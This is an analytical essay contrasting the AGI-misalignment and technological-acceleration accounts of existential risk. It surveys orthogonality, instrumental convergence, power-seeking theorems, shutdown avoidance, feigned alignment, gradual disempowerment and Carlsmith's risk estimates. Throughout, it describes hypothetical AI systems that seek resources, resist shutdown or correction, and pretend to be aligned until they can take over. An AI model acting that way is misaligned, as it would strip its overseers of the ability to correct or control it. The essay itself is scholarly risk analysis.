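# Fear of Artificial General Intelligence and Fear of Accelerating Technology: Two Accounts of Existential Risk

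## The two accounts of risk and how writers separate them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition covers a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if nobody died, but not a war that killed half the world's people if the survivors could rebuild. Possible causes include supervolcanoes, nuclear war and technologies not yet built.

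People who worry about future technology give two accounts of the main danger. In the artificial general intelligence (AGI) picture, the danger is a single invention, a general AI that pursues goals people did not intend and cannot correct. In the acceleration picture, the danger is that technological change, whatever its source, will outpace society's ability to govern it, with AI as the newest and perhaps strongest cause of the speed.

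Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual domain. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Those intentions may be bad, so a perfectly aligned system would help a user who wanted to poison someone. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast. The possibility of one is a common reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI.

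### What each account has to assume

The AGI picture needs four premises:

1. People build an AGI, and it or its successors become superintelligent.
2. Its makers fail to align it, so it pursues goals they did not intend.
3. Having such goals gives the system reason to gather resources and to stop people from changing it or switching it off.
4. It is capable enough to succeed, and people can never undo the result.

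In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sets out two theses that usually support the middle of this chain. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals require similar intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people, without malice, so that they cannot turn it off. Orthogonality shows only that bad goals are possible. Showing that they are likely, as the second premise requires, takes a further argument about how developers train these systems.

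Any of the four premises could be false. Researchers may never build AGI, or progress may stall soon after they do. Alignment may turn out to be an ordinary engineering problem. A misaligned system may have goals too modest to make seeking power worthwhile, and other systems or human defences may contain one that does seek it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has divided a similar argument into more steps and assigned a probability to each.

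The acceleration picture also comes down to four premises:

1. Technological change speeds up, because new tools help people make newer ones.
2. Some of the new technologies make far greater harm possible, whether through malice, accident or shifts that nobody chose.
3. Laws, institutions and habits adapt more slowly than the technology changes.
4. Before they catch up, some harm occurs that society cannot contain and from which it never recovers.

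Each premise of this argument is also open to doubt. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Protective inventions may keep pace with dangerous ones, though Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some attainable level of technology makes devastation very likely unless governance becomes much stronger. Institutions may use the same tools to speed up. Humanity has recovered from every plague and war so far, which counts against the fourth premise.

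The third premise concerns the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of institutions. On this account, fast technology would be safe if institutions moved equally fast, and slow technology would be unsafe if institutions moved even more slowly. The two accounts also differ in who does the damage. In the AGI account, an artificial agent works against people, while in the acceleration account every agent may be human, and most of them may be doing ordinary jobs.

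### Yudkowsky's three schools

An early attempt to separate these ideas dealt with the word "singularity", which by the 2000s people used for almost any dramatic forecast about technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, sorted its meanings into three schools in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

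The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that people expect about as much change as they have lived through. Its core claim is that this expectation is too low because technological change feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

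The event horizon school goes back to Vernor Vinge, who coined "singularity" in this sense. Its core claim is that human minds have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on those minds, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as intelligent.

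The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, which includes Yudkowsky and the mathematician I. J. Good, is that smarter minds will use their intelligence to make still smarter ones. The strong claim is that this process resembles a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of similar size. If k is below 1, the total number of improvements is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k), so k = 0.9 gives ten improvements before the process dies out. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The strong claim is that k is above 1, so capability climbs steeply until it meets physical limits.

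The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology makes better minds more likely to arrive soon, and their arrival is a reason to expect a stranger future and more acceleration. The strong claims, however, conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both Vinge's school, which holds that forecasting fails at that point, and the intelligence explosion school, which expects progress to become much faster than the old curve predicts.

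The acceleration account of risk recognisably descends from the accelerating change school, and the AGI account from the intelligence explosion school. But neither school includes a claim about danger. Kurzweil's curves are a worry only if institutions adapt more slowly than technology does, and an intelligence explosion is a worry only if alignment fails or the wrong people are in charge. Yudkowsky's point about conflict also applies to the two accounts of risk, which are easily compatible in their modest forms but conflict in their strongest. If a sudden intelligence explosion comes first, the slow accumulation of ungoverned technologies has little time to matter, and if that accumulation wrecks civilisation first, nobody builds the AGI.

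On LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's ideas found much of their audience, "singularity" mostly means the intelligence explosion, according to the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the word. It also describes the philosopher David Chalmers's careful analysis of the explosion argument. He concluded that people should build the right values into the first such AIs, which already frames the problem as the AGI account does.

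### Dafoe's three perspectives

Many people who care most about the long-term future approach AI policy from what the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls the superintelligence perspective. He also describes two others. The superintelligence perspective concerns an AI agent vastly more capable than any human, and it is most useful if capability rises fast, as in an intelligence explosion. One of the others, the AI ecology perspective, replaces the single agent with a worldwide population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. One version is the economist Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace people economically without any identifiable takeover event. Another is Eric Drexler's forecast of many narrow AI services, each superhuman at its task, with no integrated general mind among them.

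The remaining perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, in some ways like steam power or electricity. On this view, even mundane AI can make surveillance and repression cheaper, shrink workers' share of income, or upset the nuclear balance. If software can find hidden missiles and submarines in satellite images and undersea sensor data, a country may fear a first strike and act on that fear, even if no AI system has goals of its own.

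Dafoe argues that such cases call for a third way of thinking about risk, besides misuse and accident. Misuse has a culprit, and an accident has a developer who could have foreseen or prevented it, but structural risk has neither. His example is the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. These are hard to trace to one group's malice or negligence, and there was no last moment when a more careful engineer could have averted them.

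This comes close to the acceleration picture but differs from it in two ways. Dafoe writes about AI, while the acceleration picture covers every technology. Structural harm also does not depend on speed. Climate change is evidence against the view that slower technology would be safe. It built up over generations, and institutions still handled it badly because its effects were diffuse, delayed and hard to bargain over.

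Dafoe regards a superintelligence as sufficient for existential risk but not necessary, and he says the perspectives are compatible. Developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Such racing is a failure of governance, which is the kind of problem the acceleration picture describes, and it makes the AGI picture's second premise more likely to come true.

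### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh divides AI risk by how it unfolds over time. In her decisive hypothesis, which she takes to be the conventional view, "abrupt large-scale events" cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller, survivable disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

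She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, household devices have become entry points for attackers, surveillance has worn away trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. When huge blackouts hit, already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

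Kasirzadeh raises the obvious objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that went global. The reply seems only half successful, because connection explains why a collapse would spread everywhere but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which her definition requires. The pandemic is also an awkward example, since the world came through it.

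The accumulative hypothesis resembles the acceleration account in that harm builds gradually, and Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change and the build-up of nuclear arsenals. But her distinction between decisive and accumulative risk differs from the one between AGI and acceleration, since all the disruptions in her scenario come from AI. The pace of a catastrophe is also poor evidence of its cause. A technology unrelated to AGI could cause a sudden catastrophe, for instance if someone released an engineered virus, and an AGI with unintended goals could take decades to displace people.

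Her distinction has mainly been useful for challenging models that allow for only one route to disaster. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to criticize a model of AI risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, arguing that the model would have to become more complicated to include other mechanisms.

### Gradual disempowerment, a case that fits neither account

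Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could permanently lose control without any AI disobeying or suddenly becoming more capable. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as votes, strikes and boycotts, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of that output has gone to labour. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs guards willing to follow orders. A culture that ruins the people who practise it tends to die out with them.

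AI that does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply would remove the dependence. Firms that insist on human oversight would lose to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would resemble today's oil states, which need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. For example, people who live on state support instead of wages would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder ending, in which people stay rich but control nothing, from a harsher one, in which they cannot outbid machines for land and energy. They consider even the milder ending an enormous loss of human potential.

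In terms of the AGI picture, the second and third premises are missing. Each AI system may do what its operator asks, and nothing in the argument requires a scheme or a grab for power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. (They also use "alignment" for whole societies, meaning the degree to which a system gives people what they want. In that wide sense their scenario is an alignment failure, but the wide sense blurs the difference between an AI that disobeys and one that obeys.)

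The acceleration picture does not fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument either. Earlier inventions made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that only AI can replace human thinking in every area, so faster progress in biotechnology or materials, for example, would leave people as necessary as before. They also argue that incremental progress in AI is enough to do the damage. Even so, they share two concerns with the acceleration picture. Regulators may fall behind the spread of AI, and AI may change culture faster than people can learn which new ideas are harmful.

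A later classification of AI dangers, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), treats gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as one pathway, which it labels unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. This grouping obscures an important difference. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a breakdown, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require one, and the economy may look better than ever while humans gradually lose influence over it.

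Permanence is the hard part of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their practical ability to shape important decisions and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose this ability. Whether the loss would be permanent depends on whether people would notice and fight back in time.

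Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would at least try to resist. He objects that the feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues all reinforce the danger. In these scenarios people watch the danger grow, but historically people have organised: English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. He expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most capable systems exist, because people react to what they think is coming.

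This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds, but it leaves the outcome open. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes and uprisings work because employers and rulers need the people who take part in them. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance comes while human labour still gives it leverage. That leverage could erode early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of AI assistants, suggests that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants well before they face it from autonomous AI. If such teams outperform people working alone, and their output drifts away from human values, important work could start to drift while people are still nominally doing it. This is a conjecture about how individual reliance might add up,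 and supporting it would require evidence on whole industries.

### Two test questions

Since pace and type of AI do not separate the two accounts reliably, it helps to ask what would have to be absent for a given danger to go away. Two questions do this:

1. Would the danger remain if every AI system did what its operators wanted?
2. Would it remain if AGI never came but other technology sped up?

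In the first thought experiment, researchers have solved alignment for every operator, good or bad. In the second, there is no AGI, but everything else remains, including AI short of AGI. The answers to the two can combine in four ways.

| | Danger goes away without AGI | Danger remains without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger goes away if all AI obeys** | The AGI picture | Faulty AI short of AGI, or a world that needs obedient AI to rescue it |
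| **Danger remains even if all AI obeys** | Obedient AGI that concentrates power or makes people unnecessary | The acceleration picture |

Bostrom's paperclip maker belongs at the top left, because either aligning it or not building it would have prevented the disaster. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead. This proposal makes most sense for someone who answers no to the second question, or who thinks the danger that remains without AGI is much smaller.

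The scientist Michael Nielsen's view belongs at the bottom right. He thinks the danger lies in the power superintelligence would provide and in what people could then make, whether or not individual systems are aligned. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario mostly belongs there too, because it doesn't require AGI and people order the surveillance and propaganda it describes.

The bottom left is easy to overlook because both accounts tend to include its contents. It covers gradual disempowerment and the danger of a small group commanding an obedient AGI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AGI pursues human goals by definition, and that plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". People who worry about this often talk about AGI, but solving alignment would not reassure them and might make things worse.

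Two sensible positions fit the top right, although it looks contradictory at first. The first is that narrow AI could be dangerous without any AGI if it malfunctioned in power grids or weapons, and that making it obey its operators would remove the danger. The second is that other technologies will advance faster than institutions can govern them without help from AI, and that AI would help enough if it reliably did what its operators wanted. On this second view, building aligned AGI is part of the solution to the acceleration problem, and giving it up would carry its own risk.

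The difference between the two accounts can be a matter of degree. Nielsen says that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not specifically about superintelligence, but he also expects superintelligence to quickly make discoveries that might otherwise have taken centuries or never been made. Without AGI, the danger he describes would remain but would be much further off.

Both questions also apply to one danger at a time, and most people who think about existential risk worry about several. No premise in either account contradicts a premise in the other, so someone can believe that an unaligned superintelligence would probably take control and also that engineered viruses would threaten civilisation even if every AI laboratory closed tomorrow. The accounts conflict only over which risk is the main one, and that depends on how probable each is and how soon it could happen.

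## Arguments that the danger lies in AGI itself

The case for fearing AGI grew out of I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which argued for building it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

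In a statement quoted by organism.earth, Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The date was wrong, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it. Later writers have mostly focused on Good's proviso that the machine be docile, asking why it might not be.

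### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot count on a mind far more intelligent than ours to work out what is worth doing and do it. His orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He argues that a system good at searching for plans can search for ways to cure a disease or for ways to compute more decimals of pi. He developed this thesis and the paper's other main thesis at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

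Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence lets him accept that there may be moral facts, and that any fully rational agent who understood them would act on them. A system might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will occur on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day, which may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

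*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes a complete separation between knowledge and values. Classical decision theory makes the same assumption, but real minds may not work that way. This objection doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which concerns only what is possible. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) notes that intelligence and good goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, but he doubts that they would converge just because some goals are right. If programmers build a system to lose at chess, more intelligence will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to conclude that it should try to win or reduce poverty.

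Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar gap between "could" and "would" throughout. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, points out that Bostrom answers critics by supposing that a superintelligence *could* have stable final goals that override everything else.

### Resources and shutdown

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, concerns intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. He lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A system that computes pi needs no fear of death or greed to pursue these aims, because it will compute more digits if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more computers.

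Even giving an AGI a modest goal may not make it safe. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again to make sure, then build better instruments and recount. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if no other action serves its goal better, the system will keep checking and gathering resources to do so.

He adds several qualifications. Resources are of little use to an agent that lacks the technology to exploit them. Powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he says nobody fully understands. An agent might also change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. He warns that a system might cooperate with people only as long as cooperation best serves its goal, so years of good behaviour would not prove that it is safe.

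Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers conflate three claims of very different strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore seek it, and that many would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to give such concerns very little weight, and small errors in its goals would not be enough. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would pose little threat.

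Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to support the convergence thesis with mathematics. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In Thorstad's presentation, the power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the total value of the best plan that starts in s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options available from one state include a copy of the options available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. They similarly prove that moving towards more options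 tends to be the best choice.

A simplified case shows why an agent would tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can end up in any of four states: shutdown, or one of three states behind a door. If we assign four different values to the states at random, the agent's favourite will be behind the door three times out of four. With 99 states behind the door, it would choose shutdown one time in a hundred.

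Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should enter Dreamland. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, then we can't learn much about what agents will do by counting states, and the original result about shutdown is also in doubt.

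The second answer seems right, and it limits what the theorem can show. A real agent acts on the goals that training gave it, and training doesn't select goals at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is a convergent goal.

The informal argument about shutdown is stronger. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the argument about shutdown does not depend on such a bias, because an agent with a goal that takes time will achieve less of it if someone switches the agent off before it finishes. That is correct, but it shows only that shutdown sets back the agent's goal, and the agent may care more about obeying than about that setback. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*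 (2026) likewise finds that a catastrophic problem with shutdown does not follow from convergence without further, strong premises about the goals that AI systems actually acquire.

### Training and the single try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claims about those goals in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they begin with how developers make AI models. Nobody writes a model's goals into it. Training starts with billions of random numbers and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to make good outputs more likely. Lawfare quotes the book as calling such systems "grown, not crafted". Developers can see whether a model behaves well, but many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour.

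Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Once people controlled their food supply, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded in training for human approval might drug people to make them express happiness, once it has the power to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares think training will almost certainly fail to produce goals that stay compatible with human well-being outside the training environment. They expect a superintelligence would win a conflict with people but don't claim to know how, just as a spectator can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play.

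The sugar example makes it plausible that training could go wrong, but the claim that it "almost certainly" will needs more support. Developers, unlike evolution, inspect their results and try again with a particular aim in mind. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book is full of premises it doesn't fully explain. Thorstad thinks bad generalization becomes less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that modern systems understand the unstated limits on an instruction, but weaker evidence of what they would do when acting on their own, which can only be learned by testing their behaviour.

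Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic partly because they think developers get only one real chance. The book's online supplement, which *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces, divides the problem into a Before and an After. Developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment must then hold in the new conditions. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) compares this with space travel. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander so that engineers could send it new software. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They permanently lost contact with the lander, so they could not correct the mistake. A misaligned superintelligence would be harder to fix than a space probe, because it would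 have reasons to block the repair.

In the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, readers debated whether gradual progress would make AI safer. One compared AI to a dragon raised in a city, arguing that lessons learned while the dragon is young and harmless have to carry over to an adult that can burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Another replied that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions isn't enough to show that safety methods will fail, and anyone who expects them to fail has to say which change would break them.

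The defender of the dragon argument replied that if two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one, developers might see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which would still leave six surprises. The critic thought one change was frightening, since an AI that is only pretending to be aligned might behave well until it can win. But he saw no reason to think pretending was as hard as taking over the world. If systems that pretend arrive first, developers have a chance to catch them.

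As the defender says, there may be no second attempt after a takeover, but developers can learn a great deal before the first attempt. How much they learn depends on how long the intermediate period lasts, so the pace of change matters even if the danger lies in AGI itself.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report divides the argument into six premises and gives a probability for each by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones are true. It covers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith doesn't classify the premises by pace, so the right-hand column is an inference from his reasons.

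| Premise | Probability | Does it depend on the pace of change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Only because of the 2070 deadline |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Not directly |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Partly, since slower progress leaves more time for alignment research |
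| 4. Some that people deploy seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Partly, since people need time to act on earlier warnings |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Strongly |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In a note added to the report in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

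He treats the result as very rough. His low and high guesses for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%. He worries that the estimate may be too low because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, which lowers the product more as premises are added. As a check, he merged the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to his own numbers by then. Catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true. He also gives reasons the estimate may be too high. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, he says, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

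Pace matters most for the fifth premise. If AI increasingly automates its own improvement and capability rises very quickly, people have less time to learn from failures, and a lead of a few months gives a developer or AI system a larger advantage. If capability rises slowly, a frightening failure can lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban. If slow progress halves the fifth probability to 20%, the total drops to 2.6%. If fast progress doubles it to 80%, the total rises to 10.3%.

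Some risk remains even if progress is slow, because people may watch the failures get worse and still not stop them. Carlsmith thinks the main reason would be competition. If safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, careful developers fall behind careless ones. In his account, speed can increase the danger, but the danger still comes from systems that seek power.

### Why someone with this view can welcome technology

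Carlsmith thinks people might never get the chance to correct the mistake of creating a misaligned AI of the kind he describes, because it would work against their attempts to contain it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. A virus is closer to such an AI, but it can't plan.

Someone who finds this difference decisive can be enthusiastic about nearly every other invention. New vaccines, better batteries and most AI systems may cause problems, but they won't resist attempts to fix those problems. Such a person might want faster progress in medicine, energy and materials, and want to stop only AGI research and what directly supports it, such as ever larger computing clusters for training general agents.

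Aguirre has developed this position into a programme. He describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the top human level. Systems without the full combination can still be very useful, such as one that is brilliant at a narrow task or one that knows about everything but needs a person to supervise it. He calls such systems Tool AI and expects them to transform medicine, speed up science and help people govern.

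Aguirre would have governments track the computing power used to train and run AI, and set hard limits on it, to keep developers from combining all three properties. Developers who did combine them would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of safer systems would get legal protection. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He would allow more independent systems later, once people understand how to build and govern them safely. Aguirre would stop at AGI, sooner than Soares, who argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

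The line between Tool AI and AGI may be hard to maintain. A general model that only answers questions becomes much more autonomous when a user connects it to other software and lets it run, so keeping autonomy low is partly up to customers. Limits on computing power restrict autonomy only indirectly, since they don't test for it. Aguirre also fears more than misalignment, because he expects even obedient AGI to concentrate power and upend society. But he believes people can govern the risks of Tool AI much as they govern those of other powerful technologies, and people who fear acceleration would disagree.

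### Doubts about the premises

According to Carlsmith, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has questioned the classic arguments about AI risk, suggested in 2019 that those arguments had shifted over time. Carlsmith mentions that some people consider a sudden jump in capability essential to the argument. If writers drop the jump and keep the conclusion, it is fair to ask what now supports that conclusion. Carlsmith accepts that the arguments have shifted somewhat but thinks the basic idea has stayed the same: advanced agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reason to disempower people.

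With this reply, the argument keeps its structure but loses some of its force. One critic in the discussion of *The Problem* estimates that three years with roughly human-level AI, before anything clearly superhuman, would make a takeover about three times less likely. That is one person's guess, but a risk argument that leaves out such a period is missing something important.

Another objection is that AGI is an incoherent notion. Human ability is not a single quantity, and AI already outperforms everyone at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy, so it is unclear what "human-level" means. Aguirre agrees that the phrase leaves open which humans and which capabilities it refers to, so he defines AGI by three properties instead. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on the term, since it requires only systems that are very good at tasks that bring power, however uneven they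 are elsewhere. He also notes that things that vary in many ways can still be compared, as when we judge a mansion better than a shack.

The objection is a bigger problem for forecasts and laws than for the argument itself. A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends heavily on how AGI is defined, and a law against building it needs a threshold that a court can apply. Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold would cover all dangerous systems and no others.

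The last objection is that people won't build such agents, or won't give them power. Carlsmith takes several reasons for this from an unpublished document by Garfinkel. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require an agent that understands politics. Specialised systems may do most jobs better. The danger may also deter developers. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentive to build such agents, mainly because many tasks may not need a system that both plans and understands power. He adds that people have held back from technologies before. Fear of accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and objections, mainly ethical ones, have prevented human cloning.

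Carlsmith replies that planning and an understanding of the world are useful for many tasks, and that they may appear in advanced systems whether or not anyone wants them. In 2021 he noted that existing AI mostly lacked one or both, which might have been evidence that the economy would not need systems with both. But Aguirre reports that by early 2025 the major companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems, which is evidence that it will.

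People may also hand over power without meaning to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, that asked its followers for money to hire a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This was an odd stunt, and holding money is far from controlling anything important, but the model didn't have to overpower anyone to get it.

### Which premises evidence can test

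Reasoning alone can establish that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, that shutdown would stop a system from achieving its unfinished aims, and that a complete loss of control would leave no second attempt. Finding out how often training produces systems that would harm people to avoid shutdown requires evidence, and most of the disagreement over Carlsmith's estimate is about questions of this kind. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as more specific claims so that researchers can look for evidence on them. One is that AI systems know they are AI systems and can tell training from deployment. A system that can't do this would struggle to behave well only while developers are testing it.

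Some of the premises are much easier to test than others. Sales and investment already give evidence on whether people want autonomous agents. Laboratories can test whether a system resists shutdown when its instructions conflict, and whether a safety method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next. How quickly companies and governments respond to serious failures gives some evidence on the fifth premise. The sixth is partly a moral judgement, because it depends on how good or bad a future controlled by such systems would be. No test can safely reproduce the moment when a system first becomes able to take over, so forecasts of that moment must extrapolate from weaker systems.

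## Arguments that the danger lies in technology outrunning governance

Some people who doubt that AI systems will ever seek power still expect technology to cause a catastrophe, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that some discoveries are dangerous however slowly they come, because somebody will eventually misuse them and no present government could prevent it. The other is that discoveries come too fast for governance to keep up, and that people could manage the same discoveries if they came further apart.

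If, for illustration, each major invention has a fixed 1 in 1,000 chance of being ruinous, the chance that at least one of 1,000 inventions is ruinous is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, whether they take ten years or a thousand. In that case, slowing down only postpones the danger. But if speed is the problem, the risk from each invention rises when inventions arrive faster than people can make rules for them, and slowing down makes each one safer.

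### Von Neumann and Joy

In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955), a mathematician who had worked on American nuclear weapons, argued that the world was in a crisis caused by technology's relation to geography and politics, not by accidents or human error. Later in the essay, in a passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, he denied that the trouble lay in any one destructive invention. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". His main examples were nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate.

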